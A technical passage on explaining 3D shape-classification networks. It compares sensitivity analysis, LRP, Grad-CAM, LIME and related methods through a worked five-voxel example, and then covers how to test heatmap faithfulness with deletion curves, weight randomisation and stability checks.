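| With deletion of points | 0.335 | 0.237 |
| With both (LIME-3D) | 0.346 | 0.249 |

Deleting points lowered the surrogate's average error but did not improve its R-squared, so deletion's clearer meaning is a stronger reason to use it than the surrogate's fit.

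An adjusted value of 0.249 means that the linear model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the network's scores. The rest comes from combinations of segments, such as pairs that replace each other or groups that count only when complete. It is not measurement noise, because the network always gives the same score for the same cloud.

Taking more samples doesn't fix this. With 64 segments, the plain R-squared fell from 0.389 at 100 samples to 0.209 at 10,000, while the adjusted value settled at about 0.20. Overfitting explains the high value at 100 samples. It also explains the 0.883 that Tan and Kotthaus report for 1,024 segments, since a model with 1,024 coefficients can fit 1,000 samples almost regardless of the network. The heatmap from that setting disagreed with all the others.

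Coefficients from such a poor fit can still be useful. With a wide kernel, each one estimates the average effect of a segment over many random combinations, however badly the straight line fits. But the user cannot add coefficients up to predict the effect of removing two ribs together, or treat a coefficient near zero as proof that a region is irrelevant. Removing a highlighted region from the intact shape and checking the score takes one more run of the network, and is worth doing before relying on that region.

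The poor fit also makes each coefficient less certain. With equal weights, the ratio of a typical coefficient to its standard error is roughly

√( n/d · R² / (1 − R²) ),

where n is the number of samples, d the number of segments and R² the adjusted fit. For LIME-3D's settings the ratio is only about 1.6. A few large coefficients can stand out clearly from that much noise, but the order of the many middling ones is largely chance.

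### Repeated runs and their cost

Because the samples are random, two runs on the same network and shape give different maps. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the map reproducible, but the map still depends just as much on which samples happened to be drawn.

By the same rough calculation, the coefficients from two LIME-3D runs should correlate at about 0.7 with 1,000 samples each and at about 0.96 with 10,000, although the extra samples would not improve the fit. Telnoff and colleagues measured the rank correlation between runs on documents and found 0.975 for a grid of 16 cells, but only 0.615 for their finest segmentation.

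*Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for one aeroplane cut into 32 segments, the highlighted regions stopped changing at about 750 samples. Its surrogate fitted much better than LIME-3D's, with an adjusted R-squared of about 0.51, so the ratio of coefficient to error was nearly 5. To reach the same ratio with 128 segments and an adjusted R-squared of 0.25, LIME would need more than 9,000 samples. *S-LIME* (2021) notes that the right number is hard to know in advance, and its method chooses the number during the run. A user can also run LIME twice, compare the maps and double the samples until the maps agree.

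LIME needs one forward pass per sample, whereas a gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass in total. On a single point cloud, LIME-3D took 5.6 seconds with 1,000 samples and 59 seconds with 10,000, compared with milliseconds for a gradient map on other hardware. The main way to save time is to use fewer samples, but *BayLIME* (2020) warns that this makes repeated runs even less consistent.

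For smooth networks, adding up integrated gradients within each segment approximates LIME with less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this using 20 steps to compute the gradients. On a network with one hidden layer, the top five segments were almost always the same as LIME's. On a large image network, the overlap was only 0.35 by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of segments in both sets by the number in either. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the networks on which LIME takes the most computation.

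### SMILE: a different distance

SMILE, the subject of Ahmadi and colleagues' study, keeps LIME's procedure but replaces the cosine distance with statistical distances between distributions of points. They compared three such distances on a PointNet. The best variant, which uses the Anderson-Darling distance, fitted only slightly better than LIME on the same aeroplane:

| Segments | LIME, adjusted R-squared | SMILE, adjusted R-squared |
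|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 64 | 0.252 | 0.260 |
| 128 | 0.180 | 0.183 |

The two methods also highlighted the same regions. Ahmadi and colleagues stress that this variant has a far smaller mean loss, the gap between the network's average score and the surrogate's, and that the kernel width hardly affects it. At 64 and 128 segments, the variant's weighted squared error is exactly one hundred-millionth of its unweighted error, which suggests that every sample had the same tiny weight. This would explain both findings. The kernel would have no effect, and the small gain would come from fitting an ordinary unweighted regression, which always matches the average score.

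To test stability, they inserted a ball of 30 points at ten different places on the aeroplane and compared the most important segments using the Jaccard index. The average was 0.78 for both LIME and SMILE. Two sets of six segments that share five have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. The main regions on the wings and tail mostly stayed the same, but sometimes the ball itself ranked first. That ranking may be correct, because a ball of points near the wing can change what the network computes. The average is a first reference value from one shape, and it gives no reason to prefer SMILE to LIME.

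### MiSS: which parts are enough

Instead of using coefficients, *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) looks for a minimal sufficient set of segments. Such a set preserves the predicted class when other material replaces everything else, and no segment can be left out of it. This search examines combinations of segments, which a linear surrogate cannot represent.

MiSS cuts each ModelNet40 shape into 16 segments, using curvature as well as position. It "removes" a segment by replacing it with a patch of similar size from one of 32 training shapes, because deleting points would change their number and zeroing them would create artificial points at the origin. A solver proposes a promising set of up to six segments to keep, and the network classifies many versions of the shape in which different patches replace the other segments. If the network still predicts the original class often enough, the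 set counts as sufficient and the solver searches for a smaller one. MiSS also fits a linear model to the results so far, but only to choose which set to try next.

On ModelNet40, the sets MiSS found preserved the prediction in 90.2% of trials for PointNet and 87.0% for PointMLP, a newer point network. The best of four methods that explain predictions with if-then rules reached 84.8% and 65.8%. On ShapeNet, another collection of 3D models, MiSS led by about one percentage point or less. On ModelNet40, a search took an average of 20 seconds for PointNet and 39 for PointMLP. Stopping at the first sufficient set roughly halved the time with little change in precision. Xing and Lagniez did not compare MiSS with LIME.

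The set is guaranteed to be a smallest one only if the search finishes, and only for the chosen segments, patches and threshold. The guarantee also requires that adding an original segment back never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This condition can fail for a gripping network, because restoring a flange may lower the grade again.

A sufficient set can also leave out important geometry. On the part with two flat faces, either face alone keeps the score at 1, so MiSS would return one and leave the other unmarked. A designer who cut away the unmarked face, thinking it was spare material, would see no change in the grade until a later revision also altered the first face.

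## One small part explained by all four methods

Schönhof and colleagues show twelve heatmaps of one sheet-metal part. They applied each of the four methods to networks that grade how easily a machine can grip, separate and orient the part. When two maps differ, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the network or the methods. The input may differ too, since they describe running LIME on a point cloud and the other three methods on voxels.

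The part below has only five voxels, so every step can be written out. The part and the network are made up, with weights picked by hand, so they show how the methods work but are not evidence about trained networks.

### The part and its score

The part is a strip of five voxels, (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), which is solid with a hole in the middle. Voxels 2 and 4 form the rim of the hole, and voxels 1 and 5 are the outer ends. The network slides one filter with weights (1, −2, 1) over the three inner positions, applies a ReLU and adds up the results:

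| Filter centred on | Voxels under it | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Voxel 3 (hole) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Voxel 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |

The feature map is (0, 2, 0) and the score is 2. The filter responds most strongly to an empty voxel between two solid ones, so it is a simple hole detector.

### Four maps of the same strip

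| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 (rim) | Voxel 3 (hole) | Voxel 4 (rim) | Voxel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | no cell | 0 | 2 | 0 | no cell |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 | no segment | 0.5 | 0.5 |

**Sensitivity analysis** ranks the hole first. Only the middle filter position is active, so the derivatives are the filter's weights, and squaring them gives (0, 1, 4, 1, 0). This ranking is correct for small changes, because adding a little material in the hole changes the score twice as fast as adding the same amount at the rim. Squaring removes the sign, so the result does not show that material in the hole would lower the score.

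**LRP** assigns no relevance to the hole. The middle filter position holds all the relevance, which is 2, and its three inputs contributed 1, 0 and 1. The rim voxels therefore receive 1 each, which adds up to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the general condition. When relevance equals gradient times input, as it does here, a feature is relevant only if it is present and the network reacts to it. The network reacts strongly to voxel 3, the hole, but the voxel receives no relevance because it contains no material.

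**Grad-CAM** highlights the hole because the filter responded there. The score is the sum of the feature map, so the gradient is 1 in every cell. The filter's weight is therefore also 1, and the Grad-CAM map equals the feature map. HiResCAM would give the same result. The value of 2 belongs to the whole neighbourhood of the hole, because the filter reaches 2 only with both rim voxels.

Schönhof and colleagues add a last step, multiplying the map by the voxel grid, which would change this result. If each cell stays on its own voxel, the product is zero everywhere. If linear interpolation first stretches the three cells over the five voxels, the map becomes (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the strip gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), the same as the LRP map.

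**LIME** gives all four solid voxels the same value, including the outer ones that the other methods leave at zero. Each solid voxel is one segment here, and with only four segments one can run all 16 combinations and weight them equally. As long as the hole stays empty, the score turns out to be the number of sides that still have any material:

- In nine combinations both sides have material, and the score is 2.
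- In six combinations only one side does, and the score is 1.
- In one combination nothing is left, and the score is 0.

The best linear fit is g = 0.5 + 0.5 · (z₁ + z₂ + z₄ + z₅), with an R-squared of 2/3. Each side behaves like the earlier part with two flat faces, where either face alone was enough.

LIME assigns importance to the outer voxels because deleting a rim voxel creates a new edge. Without voxel 2, the strip is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the filter centred on voxel 2 responds to the end of voxel 1. The feature map changes from (0, 2, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which still adds up to 2. Voxel 1 has no effect on the output when the rest of the strip is intact, but it does whenever voxel 2 is missing, and LIME averages over both cases.

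A value of 0.5 can mean that either voxel is enough or that both are necessary. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for shape detectors also gives each of two segments 0.5 when both are necessary. R-squared is 2/3 in both cases, so only the constant term distinguishes them. For one pair of segments, it is 0.25 if either is enough and −0.25 if both are necessary. Heatmaps don't show the constant term.

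### Changing the part

The next table shows the effect of editing the strip. The last two columns give the sums of the LRP and LIME values of the deleted voxels, which a reader of the maps might expect to equal the fall in score.

| Change | New strip | Feature map | Fall in score | Expected from LRP | Expected from LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one rim voxel | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
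| Delete both rim voxels | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete both outer voxels | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete one whole side | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete everything | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fill the hole | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | no value | no value |

Both maps correctly predict the effect of deleting a whole side or the whole strip, but each is wrong about some smaller deletions. Better values would not solve this. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that none of the methods it compares can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs unless the network behaves linearly. Measuring each voxel's effect by deleting it alone would not help either, because all four solid voxels would then get zero.

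The derivative correctly predicts that filling the hole lowers the score by 2, and the score falls in a straight line from 2 to 0. At the rim, the derivative is right only at first. As voxel 2 empties, the score falls from 2 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then climbs back to 2 because the neighbouring filter position becomes active. The slope at voxel 2 changes abruptly from 1 to −1, which is a small example of the jumps that make gradient maps unstable.

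LRP's map correctly divides the score among the voxels that contributed to it, but it would fail a test that only deletes material. Deleting the solid voxels in LRP's order, rim first, gives scores of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, the slowest fall of any order. The reverse order gives the same scores. Filling the hole is the only single-voxel edit that changes the score, but the test cannot detect this because the hole contains nothing to delete.

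### Features that consist of nothing

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of feature an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of something if adding that thing would lower the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can combine a negative weight on the thing that should be missing with another input that keeps the neuron active. In the strip, the negative weight is −2, and the two rim voxels keep the neuron active.

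Trained image networks also contain such neurons. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In ResNet-50, random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen to suppress the channel lowered it to 0.03. In VGG19, random patches lowered it from 2.98 to 2.68, and suppressing patches lowered it to 0.94. Several of the channels they examined combined the presence of one dog breed's features with the absence of a similar breed's. We don't know whether networks for CAD parts rely on absences as often, but holes, slots and clearances give such networks many absences they could use.

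An earlier method, from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), searches for absences directly. It only deletes features when looking for a smallest set that is enough for the prediction, and only adds them when looking for a smallest addition that would change it. For a handwritten 3, the addition was a short line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. The LRP and LIME maps of the same digit did not mark that spot. For the strip, one voxel on each side is enough to keep the score at 2, and the smallest addition that removes that score is material in the hole. On real parts the search needs a constraint, or it may return scattered voxels that change the network's prediction but that no one would manufacture. Dhurandhar and colleagues penalise unrealistic changes using a second network trained to reconstruct normal inputs.

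The four methods can also show the hole if one changes what they compare the part with:

- **LRP.** The rule for bounded inputs comes from Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Starting from the input that suppresses the filter most, with an empty rim and a filled hole, it moves towards the actual strip until the filter's sum reaches zero. This happens halfway, when all three voxels are half full. Relative to that point, the rim voxels contribute 0.5 each and the hole contributes −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1. The map is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and the hole ranks first.
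- **Integrated gradients.** With an empty strip as the baseline, this extension of sensitivity analysis gives the LRP map, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). With a filled strip as the baseline, only voxel 3 differs from the actual part, so it receives the whole score: (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).
- **A map of another input.** Hesse and colleagues explain the same output on an input that contains the missing thing. On the filled strip, the middle filter's sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and gradient times input gives voxel 3 a value of −2. One has to explain the sum before the ReLU, however. After it, all three outputs are exactly 0, where software usually sets the ReLU's derivative to 0, and the map would be blank.

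If the hole is added to LIME as a fifth segment, which "removal" fills with material, its coefficient is zero when all 32 combinations have equal weight, because the average score is 1.5 whether the hole is open or filled. Filling the hole destroys it when the rim is intact, but when a rim voxel is missing, the new material can help form another hole next to the filled one. The rim voxels' coefficients also change sign, and the map becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5). A very narrow kernel, which counts only the combinations closest to the intact strip, gives the hole a coefficient of 2 and everything else zero.

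Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reached a similar conclusion with simulated tabular data. They trained a network to predict an outcome they had built from four variables, so they knew each variable's true effect. Gradients gave a variable with a linear effect nearly the same value in every row, while gradient times input varied with the variable's value, as its contribution does. Changing the baseline from zero to the average made some important variables look unimportant. They attribute most disagreement between methods to how each one measures an effect, not to differences in quality.

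### Which method for which question

| | Sensitivity analysis | LRP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast does the score change if this value changes slightly? | What share of the score comes from this value? | Where did the filters that favour this class respond? | How much does this piece add, averaged over many partly deleted shapes? |
| Needs from the network | Gradients | Every layer, and a rule for each | Feature maps and gradients of one layer | Outputs only |
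| Resolution | One voxel or point | One voxel or point | One cell of the feature map | One segment |
| Sign | Lost through squaring | Kept by the basic rule, lost by the positive-only rule | Negative values set to zero | Kept |
| Empty space | Can rank high | Zero under the usual rules | Can rank high, unless multiplied by the voxel grid | Zero, unless the user fills it |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass | About the same | About the same | One forward pass per sample, often 1,000 |
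| Typical failure | Blank where evidence is redundant | Map depends on the rules and may not separate classes | Too coarse, or averaging marks the wrong place | Map depends on segments, kernel and chance |

A designer who wants to know what to change should start with the signed derivative, because it covers both adding and removing material. It only identifies candidate changes, so the next step is to make the change at full size and run the network again.

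LRP is the natural choice for finding out which existing material produced the score, provided the user specifies the propagation rules. Gradient times input cannot independently check the basic LRP rule, because the two produce identical maps on a ReLU network without biases.

If a hole or slot may be the reason for the prediction, Grad-CAM without the final multiplication is a good method to try first. Ghadai and colleagues chose this version for drilled holes, on a network that also received the directions of the part's surfaces as input. Grad-CAM's cells are coarse, so filling the hole or slot remains the decisive check.

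LIME is a good fit when the user can see only the network's outputs, or when the question is about whole ribs, faces or flanges. If there are only a few such features, running every combination and printing the scores is better than fitting a linear model to them. For the strip, the 16 scores show that one voxel per side is enough, which can't be seen from the four coefficients of 0.5.

To answer a question such as "why this grade and not a higher one?", each method has to explain the difference between the two grades' scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) counts Grad-CAM among the methods that explain a single class, but Grad-CAM explains the contrast between two grades when applied to this difference.

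Combining the maps by majority vote is unsafe. In the strip, the rim has a positive value on three of the four maps and the hole on only two, so a vote would pick the rim, even though deleting it changes nothing. When maps differ, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises checking first whether they explain the same output at the same level of detail, then whether they use the same baseline and definition of absence, and then how much of the difference is sampling error. Only the difference that remains is a real disagreement about the network.

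Even a correct map doesn't show the network's rule, and none of these four shows that this network detects the pattern "solid, empty, solid". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, recommends attribution maps for debugging and a first audit, but not as the only evidence about internal computation. With three weights, one can read the rule off the filter, but in a trained network with millions of weights, one has to infer it from many maps and edited parts.

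## How to test whether a heatmap reflects the network

The hand-built strip has only three weights, so a reader can work out which parts of each map are correct. A trained network has no correct map to compare with, so researchers test what should follow if a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes. Removing the parts of the input that a faithful map highlights should lower the score, and scrambling the network's weights should change the map. These tests can still pass a poor map or fail a good one.

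### Deletion and preservation curves

A deletion test needs only the finished map and some extra runs of the network, so it is a natural place to start. One removes the highest-ranked voxels or points in steps and records the explained score after each step. A preservation test keeps only the highest-ranked part, removes the rest and repeats this with larger and larger parts. Two averages summarise the curves:

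AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σ ( f(x₀) − f(x_k) )

AUPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σ f(y_k)

Both sums run from k = 0 to K. x₀ is the intact shape, x_k is the shape after k removal steps, and y_k keeps only what those k steps remove. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve" and AUPC for "area under the preservation curve". Higher is better for both. Some software computes the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which gives slightly different numbers.

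The scores in this example are invented class probabilities:

| Share removed or kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | AOPC 0.55 |
| Removed, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | AOPC 0.38 |
| Kept, map's order | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | AUPC 0.63 |
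| Kept, random order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | AUPC 0.52 |

In the first row the score falls by 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of 0.55. This AOPC means little unless it is compared with the AOPC for a random order, because removing enough of any shape lowers its score. VoxNet's accuracy nearly halved when half the points were missing at random, so even a meaningless heatmap would get a respectable AOPC on it. For this reason, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, score every method relative to a random map. Their networks assign global temperature maps to decades, but the same precaution applies to shapes.

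A clear lead over the random order shows that the map ranks influential parts first, for this network and this removal method. It does not show that the values are right, because squaring every value of a positive map changes neither their order nor either area. To check the values, one can remove random sets of voxels and correlate the drop in score with the map's average value in each set. Klein and colleagues include this test in LATEC, their benchmark of heatmap methods, using 100 random sets of 56 voxels for each medical volume.

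Several things can distort the curves:

- **Redundant evidence.** In the earlier example with two flat faces, deleting the top-ranked face alone would make a correct map look wrong, whereas keeping only that face preserves the score. This is a good reason to run both tests.
- **Empty voxels.** If a map ranks a hole first, as sensitivity analysis did for the strip, the curve stays flat until the test reaches solid material. Flipping each voxel, so that empty ones become filled, avoids this but requires a signed map to predict the direction of the change.
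- **Ties.** A Grad-CAM map with 64 cells, enlarged without interpolation, has 512 equal values per cell. The software then removes voxels within a cell in whatever order it stores them. Shuffling tied voxels and averaging several runs removes this accident.
- **The number of classes.** Klein and colleagues point out that a two-class network often ends near a probability of 0.5 when the input becomes unrecognisable, whereas a network with many classes can end near 0. Areas from the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

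### What removal means in 3D

Image tests often replace a region with a blurred copy, which removes detail while keeping the colours plausible. Blurring a voxel grid would produce partly filled cells. Setting voxels to 0 avoids this, but it can open cavities inside solid walls, and filters then respond to the new inner faces. If the score falls, the curve can't show whether it fell because the important material was removed or because the network handles porous parts poorly.

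For most of their deletion tests, Klein and colleagues set removed voxels to 0 and moved removed points to the centre of the cloud. They report that moving points this way caused no unusual behaviour in one of their stability tests. But a deletion test eventually moves every point to the centre, so this result offers limited reassurance. *InfoCons* found that PointNet classified such a collapsed cloud as a guitar with near certainty. In a deletion test on a guitar, the score could therefore rise again towards the end, however good the heatmap is. Deleting points outright avoids piling them up at the centre but still leaves gaps that no scanned or sampled part would have.

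Before comparing any maps, one can check the end of the deletion curve by running the network on an empty grid or a collapsed cloud and printing its class probabilities. If one class dominates, the "removed" state itself carries information. *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (Tan, 2025) proposes a replacement value that leaves the network as undecided as possible between the classes, and compares deletion tests that end at this value with tests that end at zero or at the data's minimum or maximum. Tan demonstrates this on images, but a voxel grid of zeros and ones leaves much less freedom to choose such a value.

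Editing the CAD file is a better option, which photographs don't offer. An engineer can suppress a flange or fill a hole and convert the part to voxels again. The result is a valid part, though perhaps still an unusual one. This takes too much work for a curve with many steps, but even a few such edits can show whether the voxel-by-voxel test is roughly right.

### Scrambling the weights

A map can do well in a deletion test by highlighting edges and corners, if those matter to most networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some heatmaps of photographs closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The paper's weight randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputes the map after each step. If the map hardly changes from the original,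 it cannot explain what the network learned.

They also tested the effect of the labels by shuffling them, training a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and comparing its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. For the gripping task, this would mean training on shuffled grades. If the heatmap still highlights the same flange, it does not show a learned connection between flanges and grades.

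Of the four methods compared here, only two have a direct result from these experiments:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Plain gradients passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| LRP | Not tested; gradient times input, which equals the basic rule on networks without biases, gave a mixed result |
| LIME | Not tested |

Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients, failed the test of whether a heatmap reflects the network. Gupta and colleagues had used it to highlight a television stand and a bathtub tap, so those maps may reflect the geometry more than the classifier.

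Grad-CAM passed, but not on every measure of similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps on a large image network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Coarse, smooth maps tend to resemble one another, so the choice of measure affects the result.

In gradient-times-input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after random weights had replaced the trained ones in several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input puts the outline on every map. The rank correlation of the signed values, however, fell to zero almost immediately. On voxel grids, the effect of multiplying by the input is extreme. Suppose 10% of the voxels are filled, and two maps have unrelated positive values there and zeros elsewhere. Their rank correlation is still above 0.99, because every filled voxel ranks above every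 empty one in both maps. The comparison should therefore use signed values, and only on the filled voxels. The same applies to Grad-CAM maps that are multiplied by the voxel grid, as in the final step of Schönhof and colleagues' method.

LIME uses only the network's scores, so scrambling the network will normally change the map. But two LIME runs on the same intact network also differ, so the change after scrambling is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the difference between repeated runs.

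### Why a bigger change is not a better result

Adebayo and colleagues treated their test as a check that a method can fail. Later studies also used the amount of change to rank methods, which Binder and colleagues criticise. Part of SSIM compares two patches A and B through the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A random-number generator would thus get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, get some of the same undeserved credit.

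Scrambling layers from the output downwards also preserves more of the network's behaviour than one might expect. Binder and colleagues argued in defence of LRP that early layers and skip connections limit how far a faithful map can change. They quantify part of this for a single neuron with random weights. If one group of inputs is ten times as active as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores before and after scrambling one layer were still clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

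The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients passed this version, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the original. When an image has only one prominent object, a trained network and a scrambled one may both produce a map of that object.

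*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, *Smooth MPRT*, scrambles the layers from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. On two image networks, averaging made gradient methods look worse and barely affected LRP with the positive-only rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so this kind of noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

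*Efficient MPRT* scrambles all the layers at once and measures whether the map becomes less ordered. It sorts the map's values into bins, computes the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ from the share pᵢ in each bin, and reports the relative rise:

(H after scrambling − H before) / H before.

If four bins hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the values before scrambling and 25% each afterwards, the entropy rises 47%, from 0.94 to 1.39. This measure avoids SSIM's preference for noise, but it ignores position. If all the heat moved from a flange to a flat face, the histogram could stay the same and the score would be 0. On voxel grids, the empty voxels of an LRP map would also fall into one bin, so the histogram should cover only the filled voxels.

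Binder and colleagues warn against making randomisation the main criterion for choosing or rejecting a method. It is still worth using as a pass-or-fail check, because a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised is useless for debugging.

### Stability under harmless changes

A designer will not trust a heatmap that moves to another face when the part shifts by a millimetre. One common measure compares the change in the map R with the change in the input:

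L = max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

taken over several slightly altered copies x′. If the points move by 0.1 in total and the map changes by 0.5, the ratio is 5. Multiplying the whole map by 10 would raise it to 50, so the maps need a common scale first. Klein and colleagues used five copies for point clouds and ten for volumes, and found that truly stable estimates needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory. Reporting the average correlation over ten copies is a cheaper alternative.

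The useful changes in 3D are specific to the data:

- **Small shifts.** Move a part by one voxel, compute the map and move the map back before comparing. Pooling divides the grid into fixed blocks, so even this shift can change which voxels share a cell.
- **Rotations.** Rotate the part, then rotate the map back. Quarter turns avoid resampling a voxel grid. If the grade itself depends on orientation, the map should change too.
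- **Resampling.** Draw a new set of points from the same surface. Individual points have no counterparts, so compare averages over small surface patches or CAD faces. In a PointNet, a neighbouring point can become critical without any change in the region that matters.
- **Repeated runs.** LIME needs this check even when the input stays exactly the same.

A map that always colours the centre of the grid would get a perfect stability score, but an accurate gradient map can change abruptly because the network's gradient does, as it did at the rim of the five-voxel strip. Stability is therefore useful only alongside evidence of faithfulness, and the test should also record how much the network's score changed in each copy.

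Tan builds this comparison into a test called sensitivity consistency. It works as follows:

1. Choose whether to disturb the input or the network's parameters.
2. Generate many random masks, each selecting a different set of values to disturb.
3. For each mask, run the network again and compute a new heatmap.
4. Score the mask once by how much the prediction changed and once by how much the heatmap changed.
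5. Multiply the masks by their scores and add them up. This gives one map of where the prediction is sensitive and another of where the explanation is sensitive.
6. Correlate the two maps.

The correlation falls if disturbing a base plate greatly changes the heatmap but not the grade, or if disturbing a flange changes the grade but not the heatmap. A constant or noisy map therefore can't easily score well. The test checks whether the prediction and the explanation react to the same things, but a good score does not guarantee that the original map highlights the right feature. The test also takes a lot of computation with LIME, because 1,000 masks and 1,000 samples per explanation require a million runs of the network for one part.

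Tan also proposes pruning, which removes 10% to 40% of a network's parameters, and measures how much the heatmaps change using rank correlation, agreement in sign and overlap among the top-ranked inputs. The test must also track accuracy and predictions, because a pruned network that grades parts differently should have different heatmaps. A company that shrinks its network before installing it on a factory computer can use the test to check whether heatmaps made during development still apply.

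### Data with a known answer

None of these tests has a correct heatmap to compare against, but a developer can construct data for which at least part of the correct heatmap is known. One could place two unrelated parts side by side in a voxel grid and let only the left one determine the label. A faithful heatmap should then highlight the left part. If a second network is trained on the same grids with labels determined by the right part, the highlighted region should move to the right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also uses this control, which rules out methods that favour the larger or more detailed part regardless of the label.

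The developer must first check that the network has learned the rule. High accuracy is not enough, because the network may have picked up an accidental pattern in the irrelevant right-hand part. Replacing that part with others while keeping the left-hand part fixed should barely change the score. If the score changes substantially, a heatmap that highlights the right-hand part may be correct.

Such data can show that a map highlights the wrong region, but they are less useful for checking the details within the right one. Bommer and colleagues point out that supposed ground truth for heatmaps is usually an approximation, since an exact answer would require complete knowledge of how the network uses its inputs. The correct heatmap also differs between methods that measure different things, as it did for the strip.

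Measuring a heatmap's overlap with the object is a much weaker test, although it looks similar. If a network recognises chairs by their backrests alone, and the backrest makes up 25% of a chair's voxels, a perfect map of the backrest has an intersection over union of 0.25 with the chair. A map that colours the whole chair uniformly scores 1 without showing which part the network uses. Overlap is even less informative for a single part in an otherwise empty grid, because multiplying any map by the grid puts all its heat on the object.

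Planting a shortcut in realistic parts is another way to create a known answer, and comes closer to the mistakes that developers worry about.

### Why the tests disagree

LATEC shows how much the result can depend on the choice of test. Klein and colleagues ranked 17 methods with 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and compactness. For each method, they checked whether its ranks varied significantly less between metrics than random ranks would. On images, four of the methods, including gradient times input and occlusion (which blanks out one region at a time), passed this check in only about 27% of cases. About 10% would pass by chance. Three other methods passed in a large majority of cases.

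Tests disagree partly because some resemble the method they are used to evaluate. Occlusion ranked 3rd of 17 on a test that alters whole regions of an image, but 15th on one that deletes small groups of pixels. Similarly, one LATEC metric removes k-means clusters from point clouds, which is similar to how LIME creates its samples. A developer who used only that metric would give LIME an unfair advantage.

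Other metrics disagree because they were designed to correct each other. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings to keep the image more natural. Its rankings correlated negatively with those of ordinary deletion tests, which suggests that unnatural inputs are more than a minor problem. The benchmark's compactness metrics agreed with each other, but Klein and colleagues doubt their value because these metrics score scattered voxels as simple and a connected region as complicated.

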